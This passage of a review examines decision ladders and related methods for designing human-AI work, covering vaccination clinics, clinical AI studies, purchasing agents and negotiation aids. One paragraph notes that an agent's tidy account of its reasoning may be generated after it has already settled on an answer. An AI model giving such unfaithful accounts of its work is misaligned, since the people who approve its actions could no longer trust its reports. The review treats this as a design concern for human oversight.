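They also saw that some clinics called an extra dose "pooled" and others "residual", and that staff wrote additional figures in the margins of their forms. These details matter to anyone replacing the forms with software.

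The researchers also had inside knowledge. One was the lead pharmacist on the region's vaccination task force, another had drawn up doses as a pharmacy assistant, and a third had volunteered in the clinics. This probably helped them notice small problems and understand the answers they received, but it could also have led them to see the clinics as people in their own roles did. They discussed the observations every week, but the paper does not describe an independent expert's check of the finished ladder like the one Hart and colleagues used.

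#### From the ladder to the recommendations

The ladder marks where the decision maker faced uncertainty she could not control and where new technology or procedures might help. It also has a shunt from the observations to the target state, because an experienced lead could look at the counts and know at once whether to open more vials, call more people or turn people away. Tennant and colleagues suggest that software could do the same calculation for less experienced staff.

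The calculation is easy to automate, but any errors in the counts would carry through to the software's results. Suppose the records show 40 people still to come and 40 doses left. If three of the appointments are duplicates and staff have counted two walk-ins twice, only 35 people will arrive and five doses will be left over. A program would report a match faster than a person could, and the leads might then see no reason to recount. The researchers recommend automating the sums and also bringing all the data together in one place, which would help with double counting if duplicates could be detected in the shared record.

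A program would also need to take into account each clinic's goal. Smaller clinics tended to vaccinate as many people as their supply allowed, an approach the researchers call aggressive. Larger clinics generally took a relaxed approach and aimed to vaccinate at most the people with appointments, expecting some not to come. In the aggressive approach, the clinic lead calculated how many doses would be left over, while in the relaxed approach the vaccine lead did. The single ladder drawn from all six clinics includes the calculation but leaves out this difference, so a program designed from it might send its result to the wrong person.

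The other main recommendation was to put the two leads' workstations close together. Leads who worked near each other exchanged updates easily and made decisions quickly. In large clinics, the leads might be at opposite ends of the building, and some used a large whiteboard or agreed to exchange figures at set times. This recommendation came mainly from the researchers' drawings of the workplace. A decision ladder would have shown that the decision needed both sets of figures, but ladders don't represent the distance between desks. Tennant and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether their recommendations reduced stress or improved decisions.

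### AI support for clinicians

*Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making*, a University of Waterloo thesis, comes closer to showing how a decision changes when AI is present. It used decision ladders and an analysis of what clinicians said to compare ordinary electronic medical records with AI support. Fourteen Ontario clinicians took part in sessions based on simple primary care cases, such as an uncomplicated urinary infection, and complex ones.

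The choice of cases helps test what the ladder implies. A clinician who recognises a routine infection may go almost directly from the symptoms to the treatment, so an AI recommendation can bypass few steps. In a complex case, she may have to compare explanations and weigh competing goals, so the same kind of recommendation could replace much more of her reasoning. With 14 people and a qualitative method, the thesis can describe such differences but can't estimate how common they are. The sessions also took place away from the interruptions of a working clinic.

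Clinicians can use the same AI display at several points in a decision. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* combined a study of care teams in their workplace with sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while using AI interfaces. Some did not want AI information in their decisions. Many of the others used it to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall state, or form and evaluate treatment plans. The researchers did not draw a decision ladder, but these uses correspond roughly to the ladder's information, system state and options.

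Drawing this AI as one shunt would miss most of that variety. A graph of falling blood pressure might prompt one doctor to repeat the measurement, which is a return to observing, and another to reconsider the treatment, which is a move towards the top of the ladder. An analyst has to watch people use the display to find this out, because its designer may have intended only one of these uses.

#### How often researchers study clinical AI in use

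In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) looked for studies of this kind across clinical AI. They divided studies of particular algorithms into bench studies, which test an algorithm in idealised conditions, and situated studies, which evaluate people and the algorithm together in conditions closer to real work. They also separated situated studies that used old cases from prospective ones, which used new cases as they arose.

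| Papers | Number |
|---|---|
| All papers in the survey | 405 |
| Studies of a particular algorithm | 164 |
| Situated studies | 70 |
| Prospective situated studies | 31 |

Prospective situated studies made up less than 8 per cent of all the papers and about 19 per cent of the studies of particular algorithms. Their share of the whole literature is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately followed up references to find more of them. This was not a systematic review. The initial database search returned about 102,000 records. The researchers screened 700 of these, chosen by relevance or number of citations, then added papers by following references and authors. Another team could not reproduce the selection exactly.

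Even a realistic trial may leave out the joint decision. In shadow mode, an algorithm runs in a hospital and makes suggestions that the clinicians never see. Researchers can compare its answers with the clinicians' decisions on the same patients, but they learn nothing about what a nurse would do after reading its advice. A decision ladder of such a trial would show two paths with no handover between them.

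Of the 70 situated studies, 60 involved one person and one algorithm, and none involved several people working with several algorithms. In 49, a person could accept or reject the algorithm's output. No study had a person and an algorithm contribute as peers, with each giving an initial assessment before the final decision. Wilson and colleagues also noted that there was little research at the time on large language models in clinical workflows. The clinical studies they found therefore included almost none of the arrangements with several actors that the decision wheel can represent.

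Their examples show why the surrounding work matters. Two hospital alert systems could send the same warning to several people, and in both cases the organisation created a role for dealing with it first. An analyst would have to add that person to the ladder, since the alert's success depends partly on what they pass on. In another example, a doctor marks a referral for heart surgery as an emergency because the budget for non-emergency operations has run out. The referral would give an algorithm misleading information about the patient, even if the algorithm recorded the doctor's entry accurately. Testing the algorithm on a standard dataset would be unlikely to reveal this.

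### What recurs across the cases

In both the rescue and the vaccination studies, much of the difficulty was in establishing the facts. The payload operator could see an object but didn't know whether it was relevant, and the clinic leads had plenty of figures but couldn't be sure the figures agreed. Both research teams recommended bringing evidence together before they suggested any help with the choice. Experienced people could often see what to do once they knew the situation, so reliable information would have saved them more work than a recommendation.

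People also kept returning to earlier steps. The drone team rechecked the sighting while planning the flight, the clinic leads recounted doses after acting, and the clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reasoned non-linearly as information and priorities changed. An AI system that gives one answer at one moment fits such work poorly. It would at least need to take in new facts and show when its advice was out of date.

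The five ladder analyses of particular kinds of work had different sources of evidence, and only one of them put AI support in front of the people it studied:

| Study | Work | Source of evidence | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and colleagues | Mountain rescue with drones | Interviews with 5 volunteers | Planned |
| Banks and colleagues | Engine oil leak in flight | Interviews with 6 pilots | Planned decision aid, which need not use AI |
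| Northcott and colleagues | Water industry operations | Conference papers | None |
| Tennant and colleagues | Vaccination clinics | About 71 hours of observation | None; automated calculations proposed |
| *Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making* | Primary care | Scenario sessions with 14 clinicians | AI support in the scenarios |

None of the five studies observed a working AI system in everyday use. Two concerned a planned aid, though only the rescue aid clearly involved AI, and two examined work without AI. The trading ladders and the birthing-unit study described earlier do not provide such observations either.

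## Where do the tools fall short, and what do other methods offer?

A decision ladder looks like a diagram of somebody thinking in steps. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed a rival approach, joint cognitive systems. They contrast sequential models of this kind, which focus on what happens inside the head, with their own cyclical model, in which each action builds on earlier ones and anticipates later ones. Naikar reports that in 2003 Gary Klein and colleagues saw little sense in drawing flow diagrams of the mental operations behind decisions in natural settings, because the results ended up "looking like spaghetti graphs".

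*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* replies that the ladder's appearance is misleading. An analyst could join its two ends to make a cycle. The states on the ladder describe the work, not what anyone is thinking. "Is the bridge open?" is relevant to an ambulance journey whether or not a dispatcher is thinking about it. The boxes leave open how each step is done and who or what does it. On this view, a finished ladder is a set of questions that keep coming up in the work.

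The reply is stronger than the objection when designers use the ladder to decide what a new tool must tell people. The designers need to know that the state of the bridge matters, but the order in which a dispatcher thinks of it makes little difference. The objection is stronger when analysts instead use the ladder to predict mistakes. If they expect a missile controller to approve a bad choice because she skipped the trade-offs, they are making a claim about what she knows and how she reasons. A set of questions about the work can't support that claim, so they need separate evidence, such as an experiment.

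### Situations that nobody has foreseen

Control task analysis covers only situations that recur, and how much this leaves out depends on the work. John Flach describes the complexity of work by the number of variables involved and how strongly they affect one another. Both are low for an assembly line and high for a military operation, so an analyst can expect decision ladders to cover more of the important situations on the assembly line.

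Supporters of cognitive work analysis reply that its first phase, work domain analysis, covers situations that have no decision ladder, because a system's purposes and means stay much the same whatever happens. Suppose criminals lock a hospital's computer records and the hospital has no ladder for this. Staff could improvise using a work domain model, which would still show that the records help them match drugs to patients, and that wristbands, paper charts and the patients themselves can serve the same purpose.

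Some evidence supports this reply. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites a review by Vicente of experiments in which people did better with displays based partly on these ideas than with conventional displays. However, a work domain model doesn't show who must tell whom. If a drug-checking program is still using yesterday's data, the model can include the program and its purpose but not the pharmacist's need to know that the data are a day old. The reply is therefore convincing for displays, but the objection is stronger for shared decisions, because the analyst has no map of the handovers in the situations where they are most likely to fail.

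### Would two analysts draw the same ladder?

Suppose two analysts interview the nurse from the invented ward, and one classifies "Is the patient getting worse?" as an alert and the other as a system state. If the hospital then buys a program that answers this question, the first analyst will say the program helps to get the nurse's attention, while the second will say it has taken over part of the diagnosis. They would therefore expect the program to fail in different ways.

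There seems to be no published test of how often such differences occur with decision ladders, but researchers have tested some related methods. *Validating the Strategies Analysis Diagram* (Cornelissen, McClure and colleagues, 2014) assessed the reliability and validity of the diagram that traces possible courses of action through a work domain model. Analysts using that diagram start from a model whose parts are already in place, whereas analysts drawing a ladder have to decide what the parts are, so agreement on one diagram would not imply agreement on the other. Researchers have also tested the reliability of Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, a set of interview techniques, by giving participants eight hours of training and checking whether they then produced similar information.

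A project at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives some idea of how much trained people can differ. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) scored nine scientific tasks on 18 criteria, such as whether a task involves a decision and how much it varies. Two researchers scored each task from the same interview results, after practising on one task together and rewording the criteria where they disagreed. They agreed on about 65 per cent of the scores, differed by one step on about 15 per cent and gave opposite answers on about 20 per cent. Two people answering at random would agree about 44 per cent of the time, because twelve of the criteria had yes-or-no answers and six had three possible answers.

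A ladder leaves more to the analyst than this, because it has no fixed list of questions, so two analysts may produce different ladders. The differences may be useful, since a ladder should include every path that people might take and the analysts can combine what they found. But combining two ladders doesn't settle where a disputed question belongs. An independent expert can also check the result, as one did for the mountain rescue ladder, but may not think of what a second analyst would have added. Until somebody tests how closely analysts agree, the objection that ladders depend on the analyst is stronger. Researchers could give several analysts the same interviews, have them write ladders as questions, and count how many questions match. They should also ask the analysts where a given AI system enters, because that is the conclusion a designer would use.

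### The time it takes, and Applied Cognitive Work Analysis

Completing all five phases of cognitive work analysis can take months of interviews, observation and drawing. Irons and colleagues point out that small projects may have neither the time nor the expertise for such formal methods. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges this problem and suggests reducing the work by treating a whole team as one actor, where suitable, and by working in less detail. In the researchers' experience, the final design of teams for a military aircraft seemed to depend more on a broad picture of the work than on the details they had collected. They add that it is hard to be sure, because collecting the details may have given them the broad picture.

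Applied Cognitive Work Analysis, which William Elm and colleagues published in 2003, is a shorter route from analysis to display. It has five steps, shown here with the invented ward:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Map the functions of the work domain | Keeping enough blood flowing to the patient's organs |
| List the decisions that each function requires | Is the fall in blood pressure serious enough to call a doctor? |
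| List the information that each decision requires | The pressure now, earlier readings and the patient's usual pressure |
| Specify what the display must make visible | The change over time, compared with what is usual for this patient |
| Sketch the display | A line graph with the usual range shaded |

The method keeps a form of work domain analysis but replaces the full ladder with a list of decisions. It drops the separate analyses of strategies, of how people and machines divide the work, and of what workers need to be able to do. Each step builds on the one before, so a designer can trace each line on the screen back to the decision it supports. In the example, the graph would have shown the fall in blood pressure that the flagging system missed.

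The cuts save time, but they remove much of what an analyst needs for a shared decision. The table lists what someone must know before calling the doctor, but not whether the nurse or a program has that information, or how it gets from one to the other. An analyst could add this with a table of who has which information, like the nurse's, at least for the few decisions that will involve an AI system. Because the full method is slow, it makes sense to do less of it, but not necessarily to leave out the same parts as Elm and colleagues.

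### Three alternatives

Naikar compared the decision ladder with Klein's recognition-primed decision model on five factors: their origins, their concepts, how analysts gather knowledge for them, how they represent that knowledge, and what they imply for design. Analysts can use the same factors to compare two other alternatives, the interdependence analysis of Matthew Johnson and colleagues and Hollnagel and Woods's joint cognitive systems.

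| | Decision ladder | Recognition-primed decision model | Interdependence analysis | Joint cognitive systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | Recordings of power-station operators | More than 150 interviews with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others | Research on people working with robots | Studies of work in places such as intensive care units and nuclear control centres |
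| Main concept | What somebody must find out, judge and plan | How an expert recognises a situation and tests one option | How people and machines can help each other with each part of a task | How people and machines stay in control as a single unit |
| Gathering knowledge | Interviews about incidents, observation, documents | Interviews about incidents, thinking aloud in simulated fires | Breaking down the task and judging what each party can do | Field observation |
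| Representation | A template of activities and states of knowledge | A flow chart of one strategy | A colour-coded table | Stories and patterns of work |
| Implication for design | Support every part of the decision, for novices and experts | Help people to assess the situation and imagine the result of an action | Let each party see, predict and redirect what the other does | Help the whole system to adapt to surprises |

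#### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein found that experienced people rarely compare a list of options. They recognise a situation as typical, and so know which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next and what people usually do. If the situation doesn't match anything they know, or something unexpected happens, they look for more information, compare the situation's features with known cases or try to build a story that explains the facts. They may then imagine carrying out the usual action. For example, a commander at a warehouse fire may plan to go in through the loading bay, realise that parked lorries would block the hoses and decide to use a side door. She considers a different action only if she can't make the first one work.

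Naikar mapped all of this onto the ladder. Recognising a familiar situation appears as a set of shortcuts, gathering more information as a return to observing, and imagining the action as a check on tasks and procedures. But the ladder doesn't show that the commander matched features, built a story or ran the plan through in her mind. Cognitive work analysis covers these strategies later, in its third phase, where Klein's model could be one of several.

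Klein's model gives a designer of AI more specific advice than the ladder does. An expert who tests one action at a time may have little use for a ranked list of ten, but a program that showed the lorries in front of the loading bay would help her test each one. Klein accepted that people also need to compare options when a task is unfamiliar, when there is time, when they have to justify the choice or when they disagree about the situation. The ladder covers those cases too and, unlike Klein's model, it covers work done by machines.

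#### Interdependence analysis

According to Irons and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues object to levels of automation because the levels don't describe how people and machines interact or work as a team. Suppose a robot has to close a valve in a damaged building. An analyst using Johnson and colleagues' method breaks the job into finding, gripping and turning the valve. For each part, she records whether the robot can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help or can't do it at all. She then records whether the operator could make it faster or more reliable, would have to help, or couldn't help.

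The robot might usually find the valve but sometimes pick the wrong one, while the operator can recognise the right one in the camera picture. It would then be better for the robot to mark its guess and the operator to move the mark if it is wrong. A designer who asked only which of them should find the valve would miss this arrangement. It shows that the operator needs a way to see the guess and correct it, which a level on the ten-point scale wouldn't show.

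Johnson and colleagues propose judging design methods by how well they represent the people and machines, the work, and the relationships between the parties throughout the work. By this standard, a plain decision ladder represents only the work well. Li and Burns's shading adds the parties, and the "passes back" column used for the nurse adds some of the relationships. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* fairly objects that methods for defining interdependence start only after somebody has established the tasks, and deal only briefly with the nature of the work. An analyst could use the ladder to find the tasks, then use Johnson's table to work out how the parties can help each other. Of the three alternatives, Johnson's method adds the most to a ladder of a shared decision.

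#### Joint cognitive systems

Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as anything, person or machine, that can change its behaviour through experience to achieve its ends. People and machines working together form a joint cognitive system. Hollnagel and Woods study what this joint system achieves and how it copes with change, and focus less on how its parts communicate.

The combined result can be poor even when every fact reaches the right person on time, and this is easy to miss in a diagram of handovers. In one of the experiments described earlier, people who could use AI were right less often on average than the AI alone. An analyst using this approach looks first at overall performance, and so would notice the problem sooner than one who checks each arrow.

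Treating people and machines as one unit is less useful for deciding what to change. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* reports that researchers have struggled to turn the patterns they observe into working designs, and have largely not shown that it can be done. The approach also makes it unclear how to decide who should do what, or what each person or machine needs to know. A hospital could use it to find out that its nurses and warning system together miss too many patients, but would need a decision ladder or an interdependence table to find out where in the process this happens.

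### AI systems that learn

A trained model can perform badly on cases unlike its training data, a problem called distribution shift. Complex work is especially difficult for such models because the effect of an action may depend on a rare combination of conditions, so the training data contain few examples. Analysts are also unlikely to have seen these cases, so they can't expect a decision ladder to show where a trained model will fail.

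A model can also change after the analyst has finished. Suppose the invented hospital retrains its recommending system on patients from a new surgical unit. The system may now recommend calls for different patients, so what the nurse has learned about when to believe it may be out of date. The nurse's screen and the ladder would look the same as before, with no sign that anything needs retesting. The hospital could write the model's version and the date of its last test beside the shaded boxes, and test the nurse and the system together again after each change.

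General-purpose models make even the shading uncertain, because they can attempt tasks that nobody trained them for and an analyst can't list in advance every activity that a person might give them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that cognitive work analysis needs further development to account for the properties of "intelligent" machines. Treating each box as a black box lets an analyst include a learned model without knowing how it works, but the finished ladder doesn't show how the model works either.

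### Agents that go through the whole ladder

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files, sending messages and filling in forms. Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer asks an agent to deal with a late delivery of surgical gloves. It reads the supplier's emails, checks the stock, concludes that the gloves will arrive too late, compares three other suppliers, chooses one and prepares an order for £18,000. She then sees a button marked "Approve". The agent has completed every box on the ladder except the last, yet it is only at level 5 on the ten-point scale.

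A ladder can still specify what the officer must know before she presses the button. Written as questions, the states of knowledge give a list of things for the agent to show her and for her to check:

| State of knowledge | What the officer must know | How she could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How many gloves are left, and how fast are the wards using them? | Ask the storeroom |
| System state | Will the gloves run out before the delivery arrives? | Ring the supplier |
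| Options | What could the hospital do besides buying more? | Ask whether a nearby hospital can lend some |
| Chosen goal | Did the agent put speed or price first? | Compare with the hospital's policy |
| Target state | How many gloves does the hospital need, and by when? | Look at the planned operations |
| Procedure | Can she cancel the order if the late delivery turns up? | Read the terms of sale |

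The ladder can't show how the model reached its answer. The agent may present a tidy account that starts with the stock and ends with the order, but the model generated that account too, and could have settled on a supplier before producing the comparison. The officer's checks don't depend on the account being accurate, just as the repair technician's measurements didn't depend on how the classifier worked. But they only show whether this order is sensible, not whether the agent will handle the next one in the same way.

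A designer can also use the ladder to decide where the agent must stop. If the agent stopped after concluding that the gloves would be late, the officer could correct a wrong stock figure before it affected the comparison. The agent should also stop before any step that she can't undo. Such a step may come before the final order, for instance if the agent has to accept a supplier's contract to get a price. An analyst therefore needs to treat each action that affects the outside world as a decision with its own ladder. But each stop takes the officer's time and adds an approval that she may give carelessly.

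How much authority an AI has may be a poor guide to where people need help. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health that people in the United States had with ChatGPT and Gemini. They looked for signs of difficulty, such as users repeating a request or asking what an answer meant. These signs were more common when people wanted research, comparisons or personal analysis than when they wanted simple facts. They were also more common when people were trying to learn something, even though learning leaves little of the judgement to the AI. The signs are indirect, and many people who misunderstand an answer never ask about it. Designers still have reason to check whether an approver understands what an agent shows her, even if she keeps most of the authority.

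### Giving a language model the structure of the task

With an open chat window, users must work out what they need to know and ask for it. A designer could instead build the structure of the work into the program. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested this with preparation for a humanitarian negotiation. They used frameworks from a field manual for negotiators rather than a decision ladder. The frameworks play a similar role by setting out what good preparation must establish, including what each side wants and why, where the sides agree and conflict, and what terms might work.

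The 800 participants came from an online panel, and the researchers did not specifically recruit professional negotiators. Each had 15 minutes to read 15 documents, nearly 7,000 words in all, about delivering food to a refugee camp controlled by a militia. The aid organisation wanted to choose who received the food, while the camp commander wanted his guards to run the distribution and his men to get rations. Participants used one of four versions of the program:

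| Version | What participants had | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The documents and a place for notes | 181 |
| Chatbot | The same, plus an AI assistant | 260 |
| AI-Prefilled | The same as Chatbot, plus an analysis sheet that the AI had already completed | 206 |
| Co-Evolving | The same as Chatbot, plus an empty sheet that the AI filled in as they talked to it | 153 |

They then answered questions about the case without the documents, but could still see their notes, sheets and conversations. Two experienced negotiators had listed the points that good answers should include, and a language model counted how many of these each person covered. The researchers had checked the model's scoring against the negotiators' own.

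People with any kind of AI covered 3.65 percentage points more than those without (95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 6.05). Coverage was 2.36 points higher with the two versions that included a sheet than with the chatbot (0.11 to 4.61). It was 3.19 points higher with the empty sheet than with the completed one (−0.14 to 6.52), but that interval includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. These gains are small, and participants could copy from what the AI had written, so better coverage doesn't show that they knew more.

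The way people used the AI changed more than their answers did. With the empty sheet, 91 per cent of participants used the assistant, compared with 63 per cent of those with the completed one. Participants with the empty sheet also asked for more kinds of analysis, such as interpreting the commander's interests or comparing the two sides. In a sample of three messages, they covered an average of 1.68 of four kinds, compared with 0.88 with the completed sheet. They also found that preparing took slightly less effort. These results support the earlier concern about AI that provides finished work, although the completed sheet did not clearly lead to worse answers.

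None of the versions helped people to foresee what could go wrong with the terms they proposed. The sheet had sections for positions, agreements and workable terms, but no separate section for risks. A decision ladder includes a step for predicting consequences, so an analyst who compared the sheet with a ladder might have noticed the omission. People also seldom questioned the AI, asking it to check, correct or defend a claim in only 72 of their 2,992 messages (2.4 per cent). Designers can therefore structure a task so that people ask better questions about it, but may need something else to get them to check the AI's answers.

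Fewer than half of the 1,712 people who started the experiment remained in the analysis, and completion rates differed between the versions. The groups looked similar in age, education and experience, but those who completed a demanding version may have been more persistent. Professional negotiators might also use the sheets differently, since they already know what preparation should contain.

### Choosing a way of working from a task analysis

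Irons and colleagues wanted to help organisations make an earlier choice about how far to involve AI in a task. They distinguished automation, in which AI does the task; augmentation, in which AI supports a person who decides; and collaboration, in which the person and AI go back and forth, each adapting to what the other has found. They drew their 18 criteria from earlier research and scored each answer 0 if it favoured automation, 2 if it favoured keeping a person involved and 4 if it favoured collaboration. They then weighted some criteria more heavily and added up the scores.

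The nine tasks came from interviews with 24 scientists and curators about growing protein crystals, identifying genes and putting museum specimens into a database:

| Suggested mode | Scores | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 16 | Photographing specimens |
| Augmentation | 24 to 30 | Choosing the first conditions for growing crystals; judging whether crystals have formed; checking gene data; copying specimen labels; checking the copied labels |
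| Collaboration | 35 | Choosing conditions to improve the crystals; finding genes; working out what genes do |

The order is plausible, with routine work at one end and uncertain work at the other. But the researchers chose the weights themselves and divided the tasks where the scores happened to cluster, and nobody has tested whether the suggested modes work better than the alternatives. Adding up scores can also hide a single criterion that should decide the outcome. Photographing specimens came out as the best candidate for automation even though the researchers had rated it high stakes. They acknowledge that some criteria may need to override the others, and suggest the list may be most useful as a reminder of what to investigate.

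Describing a whole task with a single mode also gives less information than a ladder. To work out what a gene does, researchers usually search a database for a similar gene. If that fails, they want to look for clues in other sources, such as published papers. A program could search the database by itself, while the researcher and an AI system work through the papers together. From the label "collaboration", a developer would know to build something that can hold a conversation. A ladder would also show that the researcher needs to know that the database search failed before the conversation starts.
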